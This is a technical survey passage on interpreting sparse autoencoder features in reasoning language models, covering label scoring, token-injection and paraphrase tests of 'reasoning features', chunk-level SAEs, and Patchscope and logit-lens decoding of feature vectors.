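About 48% of the features looked like those in any language model, firing on punctuation or common words. Another 37% fired on technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% had examples that seemed specific to reasoning models. Some of these promoted tokens such as "Wait", some fired on particular words, and others fired at a particular stage of reasoning, such as when the model revisits an assumption.

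Removing each group of features had a different effect, which suggests that the classification is roughly right. Removing the reasoning features most changed the predictions for words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", while removing the technical features most changed those for digits and mathematical symbols. Removing the reasoning features also shortened responses the most, by about 4,400 tokens on average, from 7,200, compared with 1,200 for the technical features and 2,200 for the general ones.

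A feature whose examples have nothing to do with reasoning can still affect it, so the examples alone are not enough reason to dismiss the feature. Hu and colleagues found 811 features that fire almost only on formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the user's turn or the opening think tag. They also found 4,812 features whose vectors promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". Removing both groups from the adapter cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. When they added the groups back to a version of the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, the formatting features alone gave a rate of 0.2 and the hesitation features alone 1.5, but together they restored it to 5.5. The model evidently needs the formatting features to produce "wait" at the full rate.

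### Scoring a label

Detection scoring tests how well a label predicts which texts activate the feature. A second language model receives the label and some new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. Hu and colleagues use five texts that activate the feature and five random texts from the corpus. Suppose the label is "the word 'wait' where the writer doubts a result", and the model picks five texts, four of them correctly. It has classified eight of the ten texts correctly, four activating and four non-activating, so the score is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

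The score depends heavily on the texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature fires on "wait" only when the model doubts a result, but its label is just "the word 'wait'". If the five non-activating texts are random web pages, probably none contains the word and the label scores 1.0. If all five use the word "wait" in sentences about buses, the label fits all ten texts and its score falls to 0.5. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that testing on random texts can't distinguish a feature that fires on a token in general from one that fires on it only in some contexts. They suggest using harder texts, taken from passages that activate a feature with a similar vector. For a reasoning feature, useful non-activating texts would contain the same words as the activating ones. Token injection and paraphrase tests construct such texts.

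A single score also doesn't show whether a label is too narrow or too broad. In a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, a narrow label that fits 50 of the activating texts and correctly excludes 98 of the others scores 0.74. A broad label that fits 95 and excludes 53 gets the same score. Accuracy on the two sets is therefore worth reporting separately.

In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts from the label, and researchers run them through the model and encoder to measure how strongly the feature responds. Suppose feature 1565 is labelled "full stops that end a chain of reasoning", and a language model writes ten passages that each finish a line of reasoning. If the feature fires on the last full stop in seven of them, the label scores 0.7. Researchers would then test ten passages that have full stops only in the middle of reasoning. If the feature fires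 in seven of those too, the test gives no evidence that it responds specifically to the end of reasoning.

The two tests catch different mistakes. A label that is too narrow, such as "full stops after the final answer to a geometry problem", can do well on generation because every text written from it may activate the feature. It does badly on detection because it misses the other texts that activate the feature. A label that is too broad does badly on generation because most texts that fit it don't activate the feature. In a reasoning model, a generation score can also be low simply because a short invented passage lacks the long build-up needed to activate the feature.

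In a third test, which Paulo and colleagues call fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked and a scorer uses the label to judge whether the feature fires on them. They describe a Gemma feature whose label was about verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was good enough for recognising a correctly marked verb but too vague for predicting which sentences would activate the feature. Troitskii and colleagues report no scores for their automated labels, so their readings rest on what they saw in the top 100 examples.

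### Weaker activations

Top examples cover very little of a feature's activity. If a feature fires in 1% of 200,000 samples, the top 100 make up 5% of the samples in which it fires.

Kissane and colleagues examined one feature across its full range of activation strengths. The feature comes from an SAE trained on the attention output of a two-layer model, and it fires on a word if "board" came right after that word earlier in the text. After a mention of a blackboard, for example, it fires on the next "black" and raises the probability of "board". The researchers wrote a simple rule to detect this pattern and compared its matches with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but many weak ones did not.

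Kissane and colleagues give three possible reasons for the mismatches. Some were looser versions of the same pattern that the rule missed. The SAE had only about 16,000 features for a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so several features may fire weakly together to represent one it never learned. And if the model stores its concepts in overlapping directions, some interference is unavoidable. They still consider the feature to have a single meaning, since most of its total activation comes from real cases of the pattern. That is reasonable for describing what the feature mostly does, but it is less reassuring for a feature chosen by its activation just before "wait", because that activation may be one of the weak ones.

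They also looked for cases where the rule matched but the feature did not fire, and found 68 in a million tokens. In all 68, "board" was clearly not the next word. They then wrote their own test sentences. The feature did not fire on a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", even though the model predicted "board" with high confidence. It did fire when they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. These tests ruled out the simpler idea that the feature fires whenever "board" is likely to come next.

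The usual remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top examples, random examples, and examples spread evenly over ten levels of activation. Labels from top examples worked better for ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations and scored lower overall. For one feature, the top examples produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label written from them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

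Sampling more widely can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the labelling model was given only the top examples and wrote a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. When it was given examples from the whole activation range, it wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.54. It is therefore safer to write a label from each set and score both over the whole range.

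A high score on a feature's strongest examples is weak evidence that the feature has a single meaning, so scoring on those examples alone is not enough. Hu and colleagues found that their adapter features scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples but only 0.69 to 0.73 on examples drawn evenly from all the text that activated them. Ordinary neurons, which tend to mix several meanings, scored 0.80 on their strongest examples.

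### A different corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron can appear to mean unrelated things depending on where its examples come from, so examples from a single collection can suggest a clear but misleading meaning. They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each that most activated a given neuron in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels had characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

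Two annotators independently looked for patterns in the top ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of cases for neurons, 82% for randomly chosen directions, and 14% for sets of ten random sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's internal space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences differ between collections. The patterns found also depended on the annotator, as one found patterns for little more than half of the directions while another averaged 1.6 per direction.

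This experiment used neurons and random directions, with one vector per sentence, so its figures don't apply to sparse features. The best evidence that sparse features are different comes from Paulo and colleagues, who labelled features from a trained SAE and from one with random weights. The labels had a median detection score of 0.74 for the trained SAE and 0.54 for the random one. But they scored the labels over the whole activation range, while Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the top activations, where even a random direction seems to have a meaning.

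Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. In a stricter check than comparing top examples, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and tested whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This held for 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four.

Paulo and colleagues found that their label scores hardly changed when they switched from one broad web corpus to another. This suggests that small changes in the corpus matter little, but reasoning transcripts differ from web text much more than those corpora differ from each other. In R1, Goodfire found that the active features shift strongly even between the prompt, the thinking and the final answer. For a "wait" feature, it would be sensible to write the label from reasoning transcripts and then score it on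 ordinary dialogue, where people say "wait" for other reasons.

### Features with too few examples

Some features rarely fire. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. If a feature fires in only a dozen passages, a list of its top 100 includes all of them, even the weakest, and the rest are passages where its activation is zero.

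Cutting the text into 256-token pieces was part of the reason some features never fired. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% of features never fired. Text closer to the SAE's training data lowered the share to 1%, even with 256-token pieces.

Rare features are harder to study in reasoning models because the transcripts are so long. A corpus of 20 million tokens contains only about 2,700 transcripts of 7,500 tokens each. Something that happens once in every hundred transcripts, such as abandoning an entire solution after reaching an answer, would appear about 27 times. Collecting more text would help. Otherwise, one can set a minimum firing rate and leave rarer features unlabelled. Hu and colleagues scored only features that fire on at least 6 in 10 million tokens, or about 22 times in their corpus. This makes the scores more reliable but limits them to the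 more common features.

### When the label is wrong

A label can be poor because the labelling model failed, or because the feature may have no clear pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for telling these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features in a Gemma-2-9B SAE, it shows 20 examples from four levels of activation, labels from three language models and three scores per label. Three experts each used it for about two hours. They judged between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

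All three concluded that the SAE was the main problem. They put 43 to 46% of the features in a category called noisy activation, meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern. The labelling models had missed a pattern in the wording or context for only 5 to 9% of the features. A better labelling model can't do much for a feature with incoherent examples, which fits with Paulo and colleagues' finding that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as ones from Llama 3.1 70B or a person.

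The percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with the help of a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set, but the classifier's extensions of those judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed thresholds on automated scores, but the reference set showed that these thresholds passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

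Some errors appear only when one compares features. One expert compared a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that fires on "state". Each label fitted its feature's examples, but the comparison showed that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary way to divide them. A shortlist of 50 features that all promote "wait" could easily contain such pairs.

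Kim and colleagues recommend reading the examples before the automated labels. One of the three experts read the labels first, went looking for the pattern they described, and later reversed three decisions. The other two formed their own view first and didn't have this problem. Kim and colleagues also recommend sending doubtful features to more than one person. Combining all three experts raised the agreement with the reference set from about 0.4 for each expert's full results to 0.62.

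They also caution that "noisy" may be the wrong word for some of these features, because a feature can have a clear effect on the output even when the contexts that trigger it are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which covers too many kinds of sentence for a simple label, and its detection score was 0.6. Among the features they tested in the same layer, those with labels that predicted activations less well tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

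## Testing whether a feature follows reasoning or only its vocabulary

Top-activating examples from reasoning transcripts can't show whether a feature detects the word "wait" or the act of changing one's mind. Telling these apart requires texts that contain only the word or only the change of mind. The table gives made-up activations for three kinds of feature.

| Passage | Detects the word | Detects the act | Needs both |
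|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is 70. Wait, I left out the 4. | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Please wait outside the office. | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The sum is 70. That leaves out the 4, so I'll add again. | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The museum opens at nine. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle two passages distinguish the features, but a comparison between reasoning transcripts and ordinary text consists mostly of passages like the first and last. Ma and colleagues test features with passages like the middle two, which they make by inserting reasoning words into ordinary text and by having a language model rewrite reasoning in other words.

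### Criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. *Reasoning specificity* means the feature fires reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text. *Non-spurious correlation* means it doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". *Semantic invariance* means its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation of the reasoning but keeps the logic.

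Selecting features by Cohen's d checks only reasoning specificity, and all three features in the table could pass that check. The word detector fails the other two criteria. The feature that needs both the word and the act fails only semantic invariance, even though it never fires without a change of mind. Ma and colleagues deliberately made the definition strict, so a feature that fails it may still carry some information about reasoning.

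### Token injection

The first test starts with the 100 candidates that have the highest Cohen's d. For each one, Ma and colleagues rank every distinct token in the reasoning corpus by the feature's average activation on it, and do the same for sequences of two and three tokens. They then insert some of the top-ranked tokens into 500 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long. They use eight versions of this test. In the simplest, they put three tokens drawn from the feature's top ten at the start of the passage. In others, they scatter the tokens, substitute them for random words in the passage, or insert sequences so that a token keeps its usual neighbours.

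The test averages the feature's highest activation in each altered passage and compares the result with the average for 500 unaltered passages, again using Cohen's d. The version with the largest effect determines the feature's class. The last column gives the chance that a random altered passage scores higher than a random unaltered one, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

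| Class | Effect size d | Chance at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – |

Taking the largest of eight effects makes a high score by chance more likely. This matters little here, because with 500 passages on each side, a d of 0.2 is already about three standard errors from zero.

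A bigger problem is that d compares the increase with the spread among passages, not with the feature's activation on reasoning text. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 10 on reasoning text, and the inserted tokens raise its average on ordinary text from 0.1 to 0.4. If the standard deviation is 0.3, d is 1 and the feature counts as token-driven, although the increase is only 3% of that 10.

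Ma and colleagues report the activations themselves for one configuration, layer 22 of Google's Gemma-3-12B. The median is 26 in ordinary text, 69 in ordinary text with a few injected tokens, and 144 in reasoning text, so injection closes only about a third of the gap. The corresponding means are 417, 550 and 558, which suggest that injection closes nearly all of it, but a few very active features can inflate a mean. Ma and colleagues compare the altered passages only with untouched ones, not with passages that contain unrelated insertions, so some of the increase may come from disrupting the text.

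### The search for counterexamples

A feature that doesn't respond to a few inserted tokens might still respond to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore test the context-dependent features further, or a random 20 of them when there are more than 20. For each feature, they give Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro the top tokens and some reasoning passages that activate the feature, with the activation at each token. Gemini generates a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then writes five non-reasoning texts that fit the hypothesis and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages, meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

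Ma and colleagues run these texts through the model under study. They set a threshold $\tau$ at half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A non-reasoning text is a valid false positive if it activates the feature above $\tau$. A paraphrase is a valid false negative if the activation stays below $0.1\tau$. For a feature with a highest activation of 40, a false positive must activate it above 20, and a false negative must keep it below 2. The search stops after three valid examples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviews all the evidence and classifies the feature as genuine or as a confound, which follows something that merely accompanies reasoning.

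Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B fires on the "I" in "First, I need to", about equally strongly whether the sentence continues with a step in an arithmetic problem or with wiping a table. When Gemini rewrote a problem about lost stamps without that opening, the feature barely fired, although the text still included the step that 6 minus 1 leaves 5.

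Others are more debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning text for feature 14872, someone assembling a bookshelf looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. Many readers would call that reasoning. One paraphrase for feature 491 is a single sentence about how surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user means. It contains no planning or steps, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. Both kinds of mistake make a feature look more like a confound than it is.

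The search also shows only that counterexamples exist, not how common they are. A feature could respond correctly to most natural text and still fail the test because Gemini found three unusual texts that activate it and three paraphrases that don't. Anyone using the feature as a detector would need to know its error rates on a fixed set of texts.

### What Ma and colleagues found

The tests covered 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning dataset or the score used for selection. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to injected tokens. Across all 22, the range was 43% to 96%. These figures include weakly token-driven features. If only medium and large effects are counted, the range for the main configurations is 29% to 75%.

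The counterexample search covered 248 context-dependent features in the main configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine and 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. The other configurations added 126 features, and none of those was genuine either.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in the "wait" study, the results at layer 19 were as follows.

| Measure | Mathematics (s1K-1.1) | General questions (General Inquiry) |
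|---|---|---|
| Mean Cohen's d of the 100 candidates | 0.675 | 0.781 |
| Token-driven | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | 19 | 20 |
| Context-dependent | 23 | 41 |
| Average d of the most effective injection | 0.899 | 0.521 |
| Average share of activation on the top 30 tokens | 0.569 | 0.687 |
| Median share on the top 30 tokens | 0.528 | 0.826 |
| Features with more than half on the top 30 tokens | 52 | 69 |
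| Features in the counterexample search | 20 | 20 |
| Judged genuine | 0 | 0 |
| Judged confounds with high confidence | 14 | 19 |

Injected tokens drew a response from 77 of the mathematics candidates but only 59 of the general ones, even though the general candidates' activation was concentrated on fewer tokens. This may be because a feature can fire almost entirely on a common word, such as "I", but only when the surrounding text is a plan. Inserting the word into ordinary text would then have little effect. Concentration on a few tokens therefore doesn't show that those tokens activate a feature by themselves.

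Gemini's verdicts were high-confidence for 70% of this model's mathematics features, compared with at least 90% for every other group in the main configurations. The evidence against reasoning features is therefore weakest for the only reasoning model in the set, on the kind of problem it was built to solve.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues tested layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no reasoning training. In that layer, 83% of the mathematics candidates and 67% of the general ones responded to injected tokens. Because the SAE and the layer also differ, the gap of six to eight points is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training. But the similar results suggest that this way of choosing features finds much the same kind of feature in both models.

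### Why sparsity may favour the word

Ma and colleagues' theorem makes precise how an SAE could learn the word and lose the reasoning. In their model, the stream during reasoning is a fixed cue plus a component that varies with the phrasing:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to the cue and to each other. Its expected squared length is 1 whatever the value of $k$, so $b$ sets the size of the varied component.

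The decoder in this model has all $k$ directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly. Any loss must therefore come from the penalty. The activations $\mathbf{z}$ minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values.

Because the directions are perpendicular, one can solve for each coordinate separately. If $x$ is the true value of a coordinate and $z$ its activation, the quantity to minimise is

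$$(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$$

For positive $z$, the slope is $2(z-x)+\lambda$, which is zero at $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, no positive value does better than zero. Negative coordinates work the same way. Each coordinate therefore moves $\lambda/2$ closer to zero, and any smaller than $\lambda/2$ in absolute value become zero.

The cue is a single coordinate, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$ regardless of $k$. But each coordinate of the varied component has a standard deviation of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows. To survive, a coordinate has to be more than $u$ standard deviations from zero, where

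$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

By the theorem, the expected share of the varied component's squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, this gives the following values. The last column uses the exact formula from the proof, before it is simplified into a bound.

| Directions ($k-1$) | $u$ | Coordinates that survive | Bound on the recovered share | Exact share |
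|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 2 | 4.6% | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the cue keeps a length of 0.75 in every row. The penalty affects the two components so differently because it depends on how a vector is spread out. It is $\lambda$ for a vector of length 1 along one direction and $16\lambda$ for one of the same length spread evenly over 256 directions.

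Some SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the $K$ largest activations. Ma and colleagues prove a weaker result for these, in which the recovered share is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With $K = 5$ and 256 directions, the bound is 0.28, which is far less severe than 0.00007, though the varied component is still degraded.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the cue is the only thing reasoning transcripts have in common. If changing one's mind had its own fixed direction regardless of wording, then by the same mathematics the SAE would preserve it just as well as it preserves the word "wait". The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that has no fixed direction, but experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning has one.

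### Objections

Ma and colleagues' 64-token passages cover little more than the opening of a typical reasoning transcript, where a model restates the problem and plans its first step. The model has not yet tried an approach, so it has little opportunity to abandon one. This is reflected in the 20 feature interpretations they publish in full, most of which concern planning phrases or general vocabulary and none of which mentions doubt or a change of approach. The tests therefore provide much better evidence about features for phrases like "First, I need to" than about features for backtracking.

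The choice of candidates also depended on the reasoning dataset. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so many candidates were probably specific to a subject or a style of writing. Even if such a list contains no reasoning features, the SAE may have some elsewhere.

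A different selection method could find other features. Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore to select 46 features from the DeepSeek SAE, and they regard these features as capturing reasoning. Ma and colleagues didn't test these 46 as a group, though some may be among their own 100 features.

Latent attribution differs even more from Ma and colleagues' selection method. Troitskii and colleagues used it to choose features for their effect just before the model writes "wait". At that point, the word can't activate a feature unless it occurred earlier in the text. Ma and colleagues take the highest activation in a whole passage, which could miss the activation that got such a feature shortlisted. A better test would measure the feature at the last token before "wait" and at matching tokens where the model continues without reconsidering. If the preceding words were the same and the feature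 fired only before the model reconsidered, vocabulary would be a poor explanation.

Another weakness is the reliance on Gemini. The activations are measured, but Gemini generates the hypothesis, writes the texts that test it and judges the result. Ma and colleagues do not report trying the procedure on a feature already known to track reasoning. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether 374 negative verdicts in a row are due to the features or to a procedure that almost no feature could pass.

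They don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many features. They recommend treating a feature's association with reasoning text as a hypothesis to test, and the results support this recommendation even if some of the 374 verdicts are wrong.

### Later tests

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the injection test on layer 19 of the DeepSeek model. They sorted 100 features into the same four classes. They also replaced the all-or-nothing paraphrase test with a score. For each passage that activates a feature, they measure how much of the activation remains after a paraphrase:

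$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{orig}}$ is the original activation and $z_{\text{base}}$ is the activation on an unrelated text. The score is the median of this fraction for the paraphrases minus its median for a version with the original tokens in random order. Shuffling is a useful control because it keeps all the vocabulary but destroys the meaning. Suppose the original activation is 10 and the baseline is 0. A feature whose activation is 6 after a paraphrase and 2 after shuffling scores 0.4, while a feature with 2 after a paraphrase and 6 after shuffling scores −0.4.

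The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. So features that respond less to injected words tend to survive paraphrasing better, which would be unlikely if the injection classes were meaningless.

Lin and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no rewritten text. They use gradients to estimate how strongly each token in the preceding 128 influences a feature's activation, convert these influences into shares $p_t$ and compute their entropy:

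$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The result is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 7 bits if all 128 have equal influence. At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to equal influence from about 21 and 26 tokens respectively. In a random pair with one feature from each class, the context-dependent one had the higher value 73% of the time. Even token-driven features evidently depend on a fair amount of context, so not all of them are single-word detectors. A high value isn't enough to identify a reasoning feature, because recognising a topic or a formal style also takes many tokens.

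A token-level SAE has to reconstruct every token, so its training strongly favors features that track words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the residual stream over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. They then looked in Qwen3.5-9B-Base for features that correspond to five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking.

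A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used 400 passages of each kind to choose one feature per kind and kept the other 100 for testing. For each test passage, the language model wrote one version that kept the reasoning but not the cue words, and another that kept words associated with the reasoning but not the reasoning. These versions correspond to the two middle rows of the table at the start of this section. Each feature had a fixed cutoff, chosen so that at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents exceeded it.

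The backtracking feature from an SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages detected 66% of the backtracking passages that contained no cue words. The features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%, which is no higher than the detection rate the cutoff allows on ordinary documents. This is the best evidence so far that a single sparse feature can follow backtracking when its usual vocabulary is absent.

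The comparison somewhat favours the chunk-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues built the rewritten passages around words that activated the token-level features, removing them from one version and keeping them in the other. They didn't do this for words that activated the chunk-level features. The model also has no reasoning training, and the passages are paragraphs written on request, not transcripts of a model solving problems.

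*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE that, like Zhang and colleagues', learns features for whole reasoning steps. Classifiers given these features predicted whether a step was correct and whether it was logical at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. Features from a token-level SAE mostly did no better than simple statistical baselines. The classifiers used many features together, so the result fits a possibility Ma and colleagues left open, that information about reasoning is spread across features.

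Even the chunk-level backtracking feature might fail Ma and colleagues' test. It missed about a third of the passages without cue words, and a feature fails if their search finds just three paraphrases that don't activate it and three non-reasoning texts that do. A feature can therefore be useful for detecting backtracking without counting as a genuine reasoning feature under their definition.

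## Decoding a feature vector into next-token probabilities

A Patchscope uses the feature vector itself, unlike top-activating examples, injected words and paraphrases, which help to show when a feature fires. The simplest kind decodes the vector into next-token probabilities. It needs no corpus and takes only one run of the model per feature.

### How a Patchscope works

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced the method for reading hidden states, the vectors that a model computes while it processes real text. Suppose one wants to know what a model has stored at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of some source prompt. Call this vector $\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}$. To set up a Patchscope, one chooses:

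- a target prompt $T$, which is a second text designed to bring out the information
- a target position $i^*$ in that prompt
- a mapping $f$, which transforms the vector before insertion or leaves it as it is
- a target model $\mathcal{M}^*$, which can be the same model or another one
- a target layer $\ell^*$ of that model

The insertion replaces the vector that the target model had computed at that point:

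$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell})$$

The token identity prompt, which consists of repeated words, can get a model to name a vector in a single word. In a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) use "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". The words are random, but the pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. If "table" replaced the question mark, the model should produce "table" next. A Patchscope leaves the question mark in the text and changes the vector at that position instead.

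Their example asks what the model understands by "It" in a text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret". One run goes as follows:

1. Run the model on this text and save the vector at "It" after layer 4.
2. Apply the mapping. Within a single model, this step can leave the vector unchanged.
3. Run the model on the repetition prompt as far as the target layer.
4. Replace the vector at "?" with the saved one, run the remaining layers and read the next-token probabilities.

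The model produced "Patchscopes", so four layers were enough to connect the pronoun with its noun. The later layers couldn't have gotten the noun from the source text, because the second run doesn't include that text.

### From hidden states to feature vectors

For a sparse feature, one inserts $s\,\mathbf{v}_k$, where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the feature vector and $s$ sets its length. The vector is a column of the decoder matrix, so the method needs no source prompt and skips the first step. This makes it faster, but one can't easily check whether the decoded word makes sense in the source text, as one can with a hidden state.

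A feature vector also has no natural length. On real text, the feature adds $f_k\mathbf{v}_k$ to the stream, so the length of its contribution varies across tokens with the activation $f_k$. The length of $\mathbf{v}_k$ is also arbitrary in a crosscoder with the standard L1 penalty. If we halve a feature's encoder weights and bias, which halves its activation, and double its vectors in both models, the changes cancel out, and the reconstruction and penalty stay the same. Researchers therefore have to choose an injection scale, which can change the result.

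The inserted vector is also incomplete. At a real token, the stream contains the decoder's bias, the vectors of all the other active features and whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The later layers learned to work with all of this together, and $s\,\mathbf{v}_k$ alone may be unlike anything they received in training. One remedy is to insert $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + s\,\mathbf{v}_k$, which is what the decoder would produce if only this feature were active. Another is to add the vector to the prompt's own stream:

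$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} + s\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

Adding the feature vector to the activation at the question mark keeps what the earlier layers computed there, which may include the fact that the text is a list of repetitions. But it also keeps the representation of the question mark itself, which interferes with the feature's effect on the next-token probabilities. Replacing the activation with the feature vector removes both the earlier layers' context and the interference.

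Suppose a toy model has three tokens, and the three numbers in its stream are the scores of "Wait", "?" and "The". The prompt's own stream at the question mark is (0, 3, 1). One feature promotes "Wait" and another suppresses it.

| Inserted vector | Method | "Wait" | "?" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| (2, 0, 0) | add | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| (2, 0, 0) | replace | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
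| (−2, 0, 0) | add | 0.006 | 0.876 | 0.118 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | replace | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The first feature makes "Wait" the top token under replacement but not under addition, even though the vector and its length are the same.

A Patchscope can give readable results for vectors without a source prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies one to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The researchers averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of general text, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then used a language model to find a suitable scale and inserted the scaled difference at the last token of a repetition prompt. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top token was "stocks", with "options" and "investments" also in the top four. None of these had a probability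 above 0.07, so a reading can be informative even when no token is very likely.

### What the remaining layers add

The logit lens is an older and simpler way to turn a vector into token probabilities. As *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) explains, vectors have the same shape at every layer, so one can treat any of them as if it came from the last layer. The model's usual last step, with the unembedding matrix $W_U$, then gives the probabilities:

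$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\mathbf{h})$$

In practice, one also applies the model's final normalisation before multiplying. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the logit lens is a Patchscope whose target layer is the last one. The target prompt then makes no difference, because no layers remain to bring in information from it. Applied to a feature vector, the logit lens lists the tokens that the vector most promotes. The studies by Arad and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, described earlier, used these lists.

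The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the feature vector, so it misses any effect the feature has through later layers. Suppose the score of "Wait" is the first number in the residual stream, and a later layer adds the ReLU of the second number to the first. The logit lens gives the feature vector (0, 1, 0) a score of 0 for "Wait", but inserting the vector before that layer gives a score of 1. This limitation is serious at layer 15 of a Llama model, since Liu and Deng found that few features in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B correspond to a coherent group of output tokens.

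A feature vector that decodes to "Wait" may represent doubt, which later layers turn into the word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the output doesn't prove that the vector held all of it. The Patchscope shows that the model can produce "Wait" from this vector. That is enough to support a claim about the feature's effect on the output, but not to determine whether the feature represents a word or something more abstract.

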